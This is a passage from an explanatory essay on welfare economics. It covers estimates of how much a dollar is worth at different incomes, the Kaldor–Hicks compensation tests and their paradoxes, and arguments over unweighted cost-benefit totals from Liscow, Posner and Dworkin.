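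Layard and colleagues removed some of these differences. They allowed for differences between countries in how people use the scale, and in the German and British surveys they followed the same people over time, which cancels out any lasting habit of giving high or low scores. The relationship with income kept roughly the same shape. But following people over time doesn't correct for standards that rise as people get richer.

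They also point out that people's reports correlate with their friends' ratings and with brain activity. This is good evidence that the reports reflect happiness, but not that the steps on the scale are equal. To test that, they looked at how much people's answers fluctuated from year to year for no visible reason. The fluctuations were smaller near the top of the scale, which suggests that each step there represents a larger change in happiness. Correcting for this reduced the estimate only from 1.26 to 1.24, though the correction assumes that true happiness fluctuates equally at every level.

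### Happiness at high incomes

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that happiness stopped rising with income at about $60,000 to $90,000 a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). If so, λ would be zero above that level, and no constant η could describe how λ changes with income.

Kahneman later worked with Barbara Mellers and Matthew Killingsworth, whose own data had shown no plateau. They concluded that average happiness rises in line with the logarithm of income, but that happiness flattens above $100,000 for the unhappiest 20 per cent (Arslan, 2024, *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*). Arslan accepts that both findings could be true but thinks the evidence for a threshold is weak. The team took the $100,000 figure from the 2010 paper rather than estimating it from Killingsworth's data, and their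 method allowed happiness to jump at that point.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of only 49. The wealthy were substantially happier. Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise* notes that the study was self-published and had not been peer reviewed. Wealthy people may also be happier for reasons other than their money.

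Even if happiness keeps rising with income, η could still be 1 or more. If happiness rises in a straight line with log income, moving from $400,000 to $800,000 adds as much happiness as moving from $40,000 to $80,000, but takes ten times as much money. Killingsworth's results are evidence that extra money still helps the rich, but they do not show that each extra dollar helps them as much as it helps the poor.

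Estimates of λ could also be very different depending on whether a survey measures people's daily mood or their overall satisfaction with life. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes studies of American and German data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness, although other work has found that richer people judge their lives as a whole more favourably.

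### Averaging the estimates

Groom and Maddison averaged their results from taxes, saving and insurance with a British estimate by Layard and colleagues and an estimate from spending on food. The food method assumes that people's enjoyment of food does not depend on what else they buy. It gave an η of 3.57 with a standard error of 2.19, which is too imprecise to be useful. The overall average was 1.53, or 1.59 if the methods are allowed to differ in what they measure.

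The average of 1.53 gives more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors, so the estimate from recent tax data counts for about 85 per cent of it. That estimate's standard error is small because the formula fits the tax schedule closely, but a close fit doesn't make the assumption of equal sacrifice any more likely to be true. However, leaving that estimate out raises the average only to 1.60.

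Acland and Greenberg averaged 1,711 estimates from 158 British and American studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones and adjusting for studies that reported many estimates. They found a mean of 1.61 and recommend using 1.6, with 1.2 and 2.0 as alternatives. All but about 20 of the estimates come from saving models. They found no statistically significant differences between methods, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree because the other methods supplied so few estimates. Studies published since 2000 have a mean of 1.1, compared with 1.9 for older ones, but this difference was not significant once they controlled for other factors.

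The table shows how much more a dollar would be worth at an income of $20,000 than at $200,000 under each average. The Groom and Maddison row uses the average that allows for differences between methods.

| | η (95% confidence interval) | Value of a dollar at $20,000 compared with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Layard and colleagues | 1.26 (1.16–1.37) | 18 times (14–23) |
| Groom and Maddison | 1.59 (1.36–1.83) | 39 times (23–67) |
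| Acland and Greenberg | 1.61 (1.18–2.05) | 41 times (15–112) |

Across a tenfold gap in income, the top of Acland and Greenberg's range implies a ratio of marginal utilities of money more than seven times that at the bottom, although they call their estimate tightly bounded. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the assumptions behind each method.

Evidence on the VSL suggests a lower η. Acland and Greenberg cite research in which the VSL rises by only about 0.6 per cent when income rises by one per cent. If a rich person loses at least as much utility by dying as a poor person does, η can't be above 0.6. They set this result aside because the model behind it ignores people's strong emotions about death. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. If η is 1.6 and the VSL correctly measures what people lose by dying, someone with ten times the income loses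 only a tenth as much utility. It seems more likely that η is lower than 1.6, or that people's choices about small risks are a poor guide to how much utility they would lose by dying.

Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, keeps the range of 1.2 to 2.0. He warns that economists know little about λ at incomes below about $14,000 or above about $140,000, measured after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85 per cent of American households fall between those limits, but the person on $200,000 in these examples may well be above the upper one.

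### Why Hammitt thinks the choice needs judgment

Acland and Greenberg treat estimating η as a technical problem that economists can solve without value judgments. Hammitt disagrees. Choices show which of two outcomes a person prefers, but not how much better off it would make them. Robbins doubted that economists could compare two people's satisfactions, and Hammitt extends this doubt to comparing two gains in the same person's life. He argues that no objective method can show whether a person's first $10,000 adds more to their well-being than their tenth.

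Comparing people who differ in their attitudes to risk requires further assumptions. Suppose Ann is more cautious than Ben, and an economist infers their utility functions from their choices under risk. To put the two functions on one scale, the economist could assume that Ann and Ben are equally well off at $10,000 and again at $200,000. This implies that Ann is better off than Ben at every income in between. Alternatively, the economist could assume that they are equally well off at the poverty line and that an extra dollar is worth the same to both of them there. This implies that Ann is worse off than Ben at every other income. Neither person's behavior could show which assumption is right.

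Hammitt concludes that analysts must choose weights by judgment. He suggests they think directly about the social value of extra income at different income levels, or judge first how income affects well-being and then how much priority to give people who are worse off. Happiness surveys can inform these judgments but can't confirm or refute them. The weights must also be consistent with each other. He cites a result by Sher that freely chosen weights can rank policy A above B, B above C, and C above A.

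Using unweighted dollars to measure welfare amounts to setting η at zero, which is also a judgment, and one with less support than the alternatives. The averages in the table are all above 1. Even at an η of 0.6, the upper limit suggested by the VSL evidence, a dollar would be worth about four times as much to the poorer person. Hammitt's argument is a good reason to show how the results change with η, but it isn't a reason to prefer zero.

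### When people with the same income value money differently

These estimates describe how λ varies with income, but λ can also differ between two people who earn the same amount. Illness can raise or lower it. If a patient pays for their own treatment, a large medical bill leaves them less for everything else, so each extra dollar matters more. If insurance pays, poor health may limit the ways they can enjoy spending money, so an extra dollar matters less. Hammitt cites several empirical studies that support the second effect.

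He expects λ to be lower for older people than for younger people on the same income, because they usually have fewer years left to pay for and are less likely to be supporting children. A 60-year-old living on savings who expects to reach 95 has to be careful with money, while a 90-year-old can spend more freely. But a 90-year-old who is paying for their own nursing care, for example, may need every dollar.

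Dependants matter because surveys usually record the income of the whole household. Suppose a couple without children and a family of five each have an income of $60,000. One common adjustment divides household income by the square root of the number of people, which gives about $42,400 for the couple and $26,800 for the family. If η is 1.6, an extra dollar of this adjusted income is worth about twice as much to a member of the family as to a member of the couple. Acland points out that ignoring household size biases an analysis against groups with larger households. He calculates that Hispanic Americans live in households with an average of 0.85 more people than other Americans.

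Local prices have a less obvious effect. If everything costs P times as much in one city as in another, a person's income buys less there, which makes each purchase more valuable to them. But each dollar also buys less. Combining the two effects gives

λ = y^(−η) × P^(η − 1)

If η is 1, the effects cancel out, and a dollar is worth the same in both cities to people with the same income. If η is 1.6 and prices are 30 per cent higher, a dollar is worth about 17 per cent more in the expensive city. If η is below 1, a dollar is worth less in the expensive city. Lozada's cheese buyer is an example of this. His utility rose in proportion to his income, so his η was zero, and his dollar lost half its value when cheese was expensive.

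Analysts can adjust for household size and prices if they have the data. Hammitt thinks it would be impractical to adjust for differences in how much well-being people can get from the same resources. He recommends using only characteristics that analysts can reasonably observe, and notes that applied work has used income, health and life expectancy.

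## Compensation tests and their contradictions

A policy passes the compensation test if its gainers could compensate its losers and still be better off, so the test requires no estimate of λ. Other economists soon found that the test can contradict itself. Critics also objected that losers don't benefit from compensation that is never paid.

### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The test began as a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, who asked in 1938 how much ordinary economic advice could survive Robbins's objection. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts Harrod's argument that the community's gain could exceed the landowners' loss only if everyone affected counted equally in some sense, an assumption Robbins thought economists could not justify.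 Without it, Harrod wrote, the economist as an adviser is "completely stultified" (quoted in HET Website's *The Paretian System*).

Kaldor answered in 1939 that economists could defend repeal of the Corn Laws without comparing anyone's satisfaction. Suppose repeal was worth £10 million to people who bought bread and cost the landowners £6 million. The government could have taxed the buyers £6 million, paid it to the landowners, and left the buyers £4 million ahead. Kaldor thought it was enough to show that this was possible. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his view that whether the landowners should actually get the money was "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion".

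Hicks (1939) adopted the same approach a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Any total needs weights, he argued, and there is no reason to choose one set over another. Counting everyone equally is "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He also complained that Marshall and Pigou ignored differences in the marginal utility of money between rich and poor in their totals, although their own principles gave them reason to allow for these differences. He proposed instead looking for reforms whose gainers could compensate the losers and still leave a net advantage, which is Kaldor's test.

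Economists also attach Hicks's name to a second test, under which a change is an improvement if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up. HET Website traces it to his papers of 1939 and 1940, though the 1939 paper sets out only the first test. In terms of money, the two tests are:

- Kaldor's test: the gainers' WTP for the change is greater than the losers' WTA to put up with it.
- Hicks's test: the gainers' WTA to forgo the change is greater than the losers' WTP to prevent it.

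The bypass from the first section passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. The drivers would want at least $50,000 to go without it, and the residents, who are poor, could probably offer less than $30,000 to stop it.

### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that Kaldor's test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose that Rosa and Tom would each rather have one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine than two loaves or two bottles. If they could have only one item, Rosa would choose a loaf and Tom a bottle. The government has to choose between state A and state B:

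| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| State B | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |
| State A, if Rosa gave Tom a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf and 1 bottle |
| State B, if Tom gave Rosa a bottle | 1 loaf and 1 bottle | 1 bottle |

In the move from A to B, Rosa loses a loaf and Tom gains a bottle. But in B Tom could give Rosa his second bottle. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to the two loaves she had in A, and he would still have one bottle, as he did in A. She could do him a small favour in return, leaving both better off than in A, so the move passes Kaldor's test.

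Moving from B back to A gains Rosa a loaf and costs Tom a bottle. In A, Rosa could give Tom her second loaf. He would then have one loaf and one bottle, which he prefers to his two bottles in B, and she would have one loaf, as in B. This move also passes the test, so by that test each state is better than the other.

The contradiction arises because the test compares the old state as it stands with the new state after a helpful transfer. In both A and B, one gift would let somebody have bread and wine together, but the test counts that gift only in the state people are moving to. Neither state offers a trade that both Rosa and Tom would accept. In A, Tom would not swap his only bottle for a loaf, and in B, Rosa would not swap her only loaf for a bottle. Feldman notes that in Scitovsky's own example, too, nobody could redistribute the goods in either state to help one person without hurting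 the other.

Under Scitovsky's double test, B is better than A only if the move from A to B passes Kaldor's test and the move from B to A fails it. The second condition is the same as Hicks's test, since it requires that the losers be unable to use what they have in the old state to bribe the gainers to stay there. Rosa could bribe Tom to stay in A by giving him a loaf, so the double test ranks neither A nor B above the other.

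The double test does rank some states. Suppose that in state C Rosa has one loaf and Tom has two loaves and two bottles. After a move from A to C, Tom could give Rosa a loaf to restore her to two and still be far better off than he was in A. No division of the two loaves and one bottle in A would make both people as well off as they are in C. The double test therefore ranks C above A.

### Samuelson's stricter test and Gorman's cycles

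The double test still depends on who owns what, so it can rank the same two piles of goods in opposite orders. If Tom actually gives Rosa a bottle in B, the result beats A, because Rosa is better off, Tom is no worse off, and no way of sharing A's goods would do as well for both. But if Rosa actually gives Tom a loaf in A, the result beats B for the same reasons.

The American economist Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that a comparison had to cover every possible distribution. On his test, B's goods are better than A's only if, however people shared A's goods, there would be some way of sharing B's goods that made someone better off and nobody worse off. A utility possibility frontier is a curve showing the highest utility that one person can reach for each level of the other's, and Samuelson required B's whole frontier to lie outside A's. C's goods pass this test against A's because they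 include everything in A plus an extra loaf and an extra bottle.

Few real policies offer more of everything. HET Website describes Samuelson's test as highly restrictive because it cannot rank two states whose frontiers cross. The test also undermines a common use of national income figures. If a woman's shopping this year costs more than last year's shopping would at this year's prices, she could have afforded last year's shopping but chose something else, so she must be better off. Samuelson showed that the same calculation for a whole country does not show whether its frontier has moved outwards.

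Weaker tests can produce inconsistent rankings. In 1955 the economist W. M. Gorman showed that Scitovsky's double test can rank D above E and E above F without ranking D above F. The test can even produce a cycle by ranking F above D. Suppose that each of three states allows just one transfer, with the following results for Rosa and Tom. A higher number means only that a person is better off, and we don't need to compare Rosa's numbers with Tom's.

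| | Utilities as things stand (Rosa, Tom) | Utilities after the transfer (Rosa, Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| State D | 6, 2 | 5, 5 |
| State E | 4, 4 | 3, 7 |
| State F | 2, 6 | 7, 3 |

D with its transfer would give both people more than they have in E, E with its transfer would give both more than they have in F, and F with its transfer would give both more than they have in D. None of these comparisons holds in reverse. For example, Rosa has 6 in D but would have less than 6 in E, with or without the transfer. The double test therefore ranks D above E, E above F, and F above D.

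A government that followed the test could move from F to E, then to D, then back to F, and call every step an improvement. If nobody paid any compensation, Rosa's utility would go from 2 to 4 to 6 and back to 2, while Tom's went from 6 to 4 to 2 and back to 6.

### Adding up money when prices change

Economists seldom know how every possible distribution of goods would affect everyone, so they add up compensating variations instead, counting the losers' as negative. They treat a positive total as proof that the gainers could compensate the losers, but Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total doesn't prove this.

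His argument compares two ways of sharing the same goods. Suppose Rosa and Tom have 40 loaves of bread and 40 bottles of wine between them, and they trade until neither can gain without hurting the other. Rosa always spends three quarters of her income on bread and a quarter on wine, and Tom does the reverse. Wine always costs $1 a bottle. Bread is cheap in state X, where Tom is rich, and expensive in state Y, where Rosa is rich and her demand for bread raises its price.

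| | Price of a loaf | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| State X | $0.50 | $10 (15 loaves, 2.5 bottles) | $50 (25 loaves, 37.5 bottles) |
| State Y | $2.00 | $100 (37.5 loaves, 25 bottles) | $20 (2.5 loaves, 15 bottles) |

If each person's utility is loaves^s × bottles^(1 − s), where s is the share of income that they spend on bread, the compensating variation for a move is

CV = new income − old income × (new loaf price / old loaf price)^s

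The last term is what it would cost, at the new prices, to be as well off as before. For the move from X to Y:

- Rosa's CV is 100 − 10 × 4^0.75, or about $71.70.
- Tom's CV is 20 − 50 × 4^0.25, or about −$50.70.

Although the total is about +$21, Rosa could not compensate Tom and still have $21 left. There are still only 40 loaves and 40 bottles, and X was already efficient, so no way of sharing those goods could make Rosa or Tom better off than in X without making the other worse off. If Rosa started paying Tom, he would spend most of the money on wine and she would buy less bread. The price of a loaf would fall, reducing the value of what she owns. By the time she had fully compensated Tom, she would be only as well off as in X, with none of the $21 left.

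The total for the move from Y back to X is also positive. Tom would pay about $35.90 and Rosa would accept about $25.40, leaving an apparent surplus of $10.50. According to Feldman, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later proved that the sum of compensating variations is never negative for a move between two efficient states, and that it is generally positive if relative prices change and people can substitute one good for another. An analyst who relied on the sum would therefore approve almost any redistribution of wealth, as well as its reversal.

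The problem disappears if the policy does not change relative prices, as most cost-benefit studies assume. It also disappears if people never switch to cheaper goods, or if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. Assuming constant relative prices is reasonable for the bypass, which is too small to affect the price of bread or wine. It does not fit Kaldor's example, since the repeal of the Corn Laws was supposed to make bread cheaper. A positive sum of compensating variations therefore could not have shown that repeal passed his test, though it may still have passed.

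### When WTP and WTA favour different outcomes

Even if no prices change, Kaldor's and Hicks's tests can give opposite results. Suppose a factory gains $2,000 a month from polluting the air around a poor resident's home. The resident would pay at most $500 a month to stop the pollution but would demand $5,000 to allow it.

| Proposal | Kaldor's test | Hicks's test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban pollution that is now legal | Fails, because the resident would pay $500 and the factory would want $2,000 | Passes, because the factory would pay $2,000 and the resident would want $5,000 to forgo the ban |
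| Allow pollution that is now illegal | Fails, because the factory would pay $2,000 and the resident would want $5,000 | Passes, because the resident would pay $500 and the factory would want $2,000 to stay clean |

Neither starting to pollute nor stopping passes Kaldor's test, so by that test the factory should continue if it is already polluting, and the air should stay clean if it is clean now. Both changes pass Hicks's test, which therefore favors whichever one is proposed. Scitovsky's double test requires a change to pass both Kaldor's and Hicks's tests, so neither change passes. The sum of compensating variations favored both moves between X and Y, but here it favors neither change.

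An ordinary utility function can produce the resident's seemingly inconsistent answers. Suppose that the resident has an income, y, of about $556 a month and a utility of ln(y), and that the pollution reduces this utility by ln(10), or about 2.3. The resident would pay up to 90 per cent of their income to stop the pollution, so WTP is $500. To put up with it, they would need their income to rise tenfold, so WTA is nine times their current income, or $5,000. A resident with $2,300 a month who suffered the same loss of utility would pay up to $2,070 and outbid the factory. The first resident offers less only because their income is lower.

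Lozada (2024) writes in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* that many environmental economics textbooks treat large gaps between WTP and WTA as irrational. A common explanation is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. Lozada cites Michael Hanemann, who showed in 1991 that WTP and WTA can differ very widely even for a fully rational consumer. Psychology may widen the gap, but analysts can't remove it just by correcting people's mistakes.

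Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that the compensation test was already ambiguous whenever its two parts conflicted, and that gaps between WTP and WTA larger than standard theory predicts only make such conflicts more likely. He distinguishes policies whose costs and benefits fall on the same people from those that help some people and harm others. Framing makes no difference to a woman deciding whether to spend $2,000 of her own money on an air filter. She can ask whether she would pay more than $2,000 for cleaner air or whether, having paid, she would want more than $2,000 to give it up, but either way she is comparing cleaner air with $2,000 more to spend.

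The framing matters because the factory and the resident are different parties. Using the resident's WTP treats the factory as entitled to pollute, while using WTA treats the resident as entitled to clean air. Hammitt thinks it more useful to ask directly whether the benefits to some people justify the harm to others than to obscure that question with a technical debate about measures. His advice is sound here, because choosing between $500 and $5,000 settles the dispute and neither test gives the analyst a basis for that choice.

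Because the results of compensation tests depend on the starting point, people with the power to set it have an advantage. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) criticises legal scholars who want courts to maximise efficiency. It argues that efficiency tests favour the wealthy, either because the results depend on who already owns what or because the tests reward parties who have political influence or can afford to sue quickly. A company that starts polluting before anyone has written a rule makes pollution the existing state, which Kaldor's test then protects. But the test gives the same protection to a poor resident who already has a legal right to clean air, so it favours the rich only to the extent that they own more and have more say over the law.

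### The objection to unpaid compensation

A compensation test would face a moral objection even if it were free of contradictions. If the drivers pay the residents enough to make up for the noise, the bypass passes the Pareto test and needs no weaker one to justify it. If they don't pay, the residents are worse off, and it is hard to see why the drivers' ability to compensate them should make that loss acceptable.

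In a 1950 critique quoted by HET Website, the economist Ian Little doubted that many people in England would call a change an increase in the community's wealth if it made the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they "could (but would not)" overcompensate the poor. John Chipman and James Moore wrote in 1978, as quoted by Lozada, that to advocate the test as Kaldor did is "to wash one's hands of the responsibility for one's own actions".

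Before a government can design a package that leaves everyone better off, it has to know whether the gainers can afford to compensate the losers. Kaldor's test is meant to determine this, so the claim that paid compensation makes the test unnecessary is slightly too strong. Using the test to find such packages is much easier to defend than using it to approve changes without compensation.

Hicks was less comfortable with unpaid compensation than the later use of his name suggests. He wrote that reforms had usually gone through without it, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" large enough to give sound policy a bad name. He did not think that losers should always receive compensation, since an economist might feel that they did not deserve much consideration or that they should have allowed for the risk. He thought the second reason was probably decisive for ordinary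 changes such as new inventions, but warned that treating it as always decisive would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a compensation scheme that would leave the distribution of income roughly unchanged.

Such a scheme has costs of its own. Suppose that a reform is worth $100 to the gainers and costs the losers $90. If each dollar of compensation costs the gainers $1.20, because the tax that raises it discourages work, full compensation would cost them $108, more than the reform is worth to them. The reform still passes the test, because the test leaves out the cost of transferring money, but compensation could not make it a Pareto improvement. Hicks accepted that allowing for these costs would probably mean rejecting many reforms that offer only a small gain.

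Defenders of leaving compensation unpaid had two other replies. Hicks suggested in 1941 that people who lose from one change will gain from others if a society applies the test consistently, though nothing in the test ensures this. Kaldor and Scitovsky argued more modestly that the test shows what is economically possible, and that politicians should decide whether to make the change and whether to compensate the losers. HET Website considers this perhaps the best of the defences. It protects an economist who only reports that a bypass passes the test, but not one who recommends building it without compensation, because that economist is judging that the drivers' gains justify the residents' losses.

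### What the tests still establish

The tests are most reliable for detecting waste. In an example adapted from Hicks, two regions both produce wheat and cloth. The north can make three more rolls of cloth for each ton of wheat it gives up, while the south can make only one. If the north grows one ton less wheat, it gains three rolls of cloth. If the south makes two fewer rolls of cloth, it gains two tons of wheat. Together they now have one more ton of wheat and one more roll of cloth, so some way of sharing the goods would leave everyone better off, whatever the original distribution. The change passes Samuelson's test as well as Kaldor's.

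When a policy produces more of some things and less of others, passing a compensation test is weaker evidence in its favour. Graaff (1989) argues in *Kaldor on Welfare* that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. To guard against contradictions, he proposes that economists ask whether compensation would be possible in an imaginary economy that can produce less than the real one. A policy would then have to pass by a margin, which would rule out some cases where a small apparent gain could support either conclusion.

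For a small project that leaves prices almost unchanged, the money version of Kaldor's test can still show whether there is a surplus to share. With the bypass, the drivers and residents could bargain over the $20,000 left after full compensation. If the drivers would pay only $25,000, they could not compensate the residents and still gain. Anyone who still wanted the bypass would then have to argue that the drivers' gains matter more than the residents' losses. Someone who wants it built without compensation has to make the same argument even when the drivers would pay $50,000.

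## Arguments for leaving the money unweighted

Many economists accept that a dollar matters more to the bypass's poor neighbours than to its well-paid drivers, but think governments should still judge the bypass by its unweighted total. Some expect the neighbours to gain from other projects, and some would rather help them through the tax system. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that the total is worth maximising for its own sake.

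### Gains that even out over many decisions

Hotelling (1990), in *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, first published in 1938, argued that general welfare is highest when everything sells at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. One more car on a finished bridge costs almost nothing, so on this view crossing should be free and taxes should pay for the bridge. Someone who pays the tax but never crosses the bridge loses. Defenders reply that this person will probably gain from the next bridge or railway. Hicks thought in 1941 that if a society always followed the compensation test, there was "a strong probability that almost all" its members would eventually be better off (quoted in Liscow, *Is Efficiency Biased?*, 2018).

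Suppose that each policy gives $150 to each person in half the population and costs everyone else $100, with the halves chosen at random each time. One such policy leaves half the population worse off. After 100 of them, people are $2,500 ahead on average and about 97 per cent have gained overall. Because nearly everybody is better off, the argument doesn't depend on comparing one person's utility with another's.

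But this works only if rich and poor are equally likely to gain. Suppose instead that a rich person has a 65 per cent chance of gaining from each policy and a poor person has a 35 per cent chance. If there are as many rich people as poor, the average gain is still $25 per policy, but the rich gain $62.50 on average and the poor lose $12.50. More policies now make the poor worse off. After 100 policies, only about one poor person in eight has gained overall, and after 400, fewer than one in fifty has.

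Liscow, a law professor at Yale, asks which policies tilt the odds in this way. In his example, smoke from a factory would force the laundromat next door to buy a $10,000 air purifier, but the factory could stop the smoke with $5,000 worth of scrubbers. He then replaces the laundromat with a house. The smoke makes the homeowner ill but costs them no money. A rich homeowner would pay $10,000 for clean air and a poor one $2,500.

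| Who suffers from the smoke | WTP to stop it | Cost of scrubbers | Result of maximising total WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundromat with a rich owner | $10,000 | $5,000 | Clean air |
| Laundromat with a poor owner | $10,000 | $5,000 | Clean air |
| Rich homeowner | $10,000 | $5,000 | Clean air |
| Poor homeowner | $2,500 | $5,000 | Smoke |

Both laundromat owners would pay up to $10,000 to avoid losing $10,000, so their incomes make no difference. Liscow calls such policies neutral, but considers the policy towards homeowners rich-biased because rich homeowners are more likely to get clean air and do not have to pay for it.

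The evening-out argument is plausible, though not certain, for neutral policies such as rules about contracts between businesses. A poor owner who can't borrow might be unable to offer $10,000, although Liscow thinks real analyses would ignore this and count a dollar of profit as a dollar. Rich people also own more businesses, so a long series of rules that raise profits could still help them most.

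The argument fails for rich-biased policies, because using the same method again produces the same bias. A policy is rich-biased when the income elasticity of WTP is positive. That elasticity is η plus the income elasticity of the utility gain, so a good avoids the bias only if the utility gain falls with income at least as fast as λ does. Liscow can think of few examples. Bus services may qualify because rich people have cars, and public swimming pools because rich people can build their own. But the rich would still pay more for transport as a whole.

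Some official guidance builds in the bias. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued time saved by air and high-speed rail passengers more highly than time saved by other intercity travellers, because those passengers had higher incomes. Applicants to one federal grant programme had to use these values, so an airport project could look better than a bus project that saved as many hours.

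Liscow doesn't need an estimate of λ to make this case, because he asks who gets clean air, not how much utility they get from it. So even someone who agrees with Robbins about comparing utilities can accept his argument.

### Redistributing through taxes

Another defence is that governments should choose policies by the unweighted total and help the poor through taxes and transfers. According to Liscow, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published the first mathematical statement of this argument in 1979. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell applied it to the law in 1994. They argued that if courts award extra damages to poor accident victims, drivers will take too much care, and people will have less reason to earn more because they would lose the extra damages. An income tax also discourages earning, but it doesn't distort how people drive.

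Suppose a town has equal numbers of low earners on $20,000 and high earners on $60,000. It can afford either a road or a bus service, which cost the same. The table shows what each option is worth to each person per year, and how much that value changes when a low earner becomes a high earner.

| | Low earner | High earner | Change when a low earner becomes a high earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | $200 | $1,000 | +$800 |
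| Bus | $500 | $100 | −$400 |
| Road with a tax change | $800 | $400 | −$400 |

For each pair of one low earner and one high earner, the road is worth $1,200 and the bus $600. If a council chooses the bus to help the poor, a low earner who finds a better job loses $400 of benefit instead of gaining $800, as they would with the road. Choosing the bus therefore reduces the reward for earning another $40,000 by $1,200, as an extra 3 per cent tax on those earnings would, and also leaves the town with the less valuable service.

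Now suppose the town builds the road, taxes each high earner an extra $900 and pays each low earner $300. Everyone is as well off as they would have been with the bus, and the reward for earning more is the same too. But the town has $600 left over for each pair of one high and one low earner. If it divides this equally between them, the low earner ends up with $800 and the high earner with $400, as in the last row, and both prefer this to the bus.

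In the example, the bus harms work incentives as much as taxes do, so that harm is no reason to prefer the bus. Everyone also ends up better off, and showing this doesn't require comparing different people's utility. But the example assumes that people with the same income benefit equally. If some low earners never take the bus, a payment based on income will give them too much and regular passengers too little. The example also assumes that the services don't affect work in other ways, as a bus would if it let people reach better jobs.

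A more serious problem is that the tax change may never happen. Liscow points out that textbooks usually say governments should redistribute through taxes, not that they do. Kaplow has suggested that there may be "a sort of political equilibrium" in which voters want a certain amount of redistribution and policies as a whole tend to preserve it. If so, choosing the bus to help the poor would be pointless, because voters would respond by cutting transfers.

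The evidence on whether governments offset the distributional effects of their policies is thin and mixed. Liscow found that when state courts ordered more spending on schools, which mainly benefited the poor, taxes and other spending did not offset the gain even decades later. But when courts ordered more spending on prisons, states appear to have paid for it by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. Compensation may also be worth little if it is delayed. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

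The town's best choice depends on how likely the tax change is. If η is 1.6, a dollar is worth about 5.8 times as much to a low earner as to a high earner. In high earners' dollars, the bus is then worth about $3,000 per pair, and the road is worth about $2,160 without the tax change. If the tax change moved $300 from each high earner to a low earner, the road would be worth about $3,600. The council should therefore build the road only if it thinks the chance of the tax change is above about 58 per cent. If η is 1, the bus and the road are equally good without the tax change, so even a small chance of it makes the road the better choice.

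Liscow thinks governments should depart from the unweighted total only when a policy is biased toward the rich and compensation is unlikely. A legislature can build a road and change taxes in the same session, but a court, a regulator or the developer of an AI system has no power to tax. His rule is sensible, although it requires officials to predict whether politicians will compensate the losers, and he admits that nobody knows how often governments offset the effects of their policies.

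Some losses are also too large for money to compensate. Suppose that η is 2 and that a person's utility is −1/y plus a separate amount for health. Because −1/y is always below zero, someone with an income of $20,000 can gain less than 1/20,000 from extra money, and they would lose 1/20,000 if their income fell to $10,000. If pollution harms them at least as much as that fall in income would, no payment can compensate them. An analyst who used their WTA would have to reject the pollution, but one who used their WTP, which can't exceed what they can afford, might approve it and wrongly assume that a tax cut could repair the harm. Even when a tax cut can compensate people for a small risk of death, it can't compensate those who die.

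### Wealth as the aim

Posner defended unweighted totals more boldly in 1979 and 1980. He argued that the law should maximise wealth, by which he meant the total money value of everything in society, measured by what owners would accept to part with it or what others would pay for it. Glick and Lozada observe that every lawsuit has a loser, so the Pareto test is little use in court. Posner also thought that maximising wealth avoided some ugly results of maximising utility. A sadist's pleasure counts towards total utility, but under wealth maximisation he would have to buy his victims' consent.

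Ronald Dworkin answered him in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980) with an example that Liscow retells. Derek is poor and loves a book he owns, but he would sell it for $2. Amartya is rich and not very interested in the book, but he would pay $3. If Derek sells it to him for $2.50, each gains 50 cents and society's wealth rises by $1. Wealth rises by the same $1 if the government takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya for nothing, even though Derek has lost a book he loved to someone who hardly wanted it.

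If wealth were valuable in itself, the forced transfer would make society better in at least one respect, but it is hard to see which. The voluntary sale is good because it leaves both men better off, and this explanation doesn't require giving any value to the extra dollar of wealth. Liscow remarks that in many markets Derek and Amartya would already have traded, so the government would have no reason to step in. That limits how often such cases arise, but it doesn't show that wealth is valuable in itself. Someone could instead defend wealth as a means to welfare, but then it matters who gets the money, because λ differs between rich and poor.

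A court also can't always use wealth maximisation to decide who should own something in the first place. In the earlier dispute between a factory and a poor resident, each would value the right more than the other if they held it, so either assignment maximises wealth.

Posner also appealed to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has accepted the risk of losing, and someone who buys a house cheaply because a factory may open nearby has already received compensation in the price. Where people had made no such bargain, Posner asked what they would have agreed to in advance. He thought drivers would accept a rule that denied them damages for some accidents if it reduced the combined cost of insurance and accidents.

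His argument is convincing for drivers who are about as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one. It is much weaker for people who know they are likely to lose. A poor homeowner who would offer only $2,500 for clean air has no reason to accept a rule that gives it only to people who would pay more than $5,000. She may also have bought her house before anyone thought of building a factory.

If Posner asked what she would agree to without knowing whether she would be rich or poor, the answer would support using weights. Someone who wanted to maximise expected utility and had an equal chance of being the attorney or the custodian would reject the policy in the earlier example, even though its unweighted total is positive.

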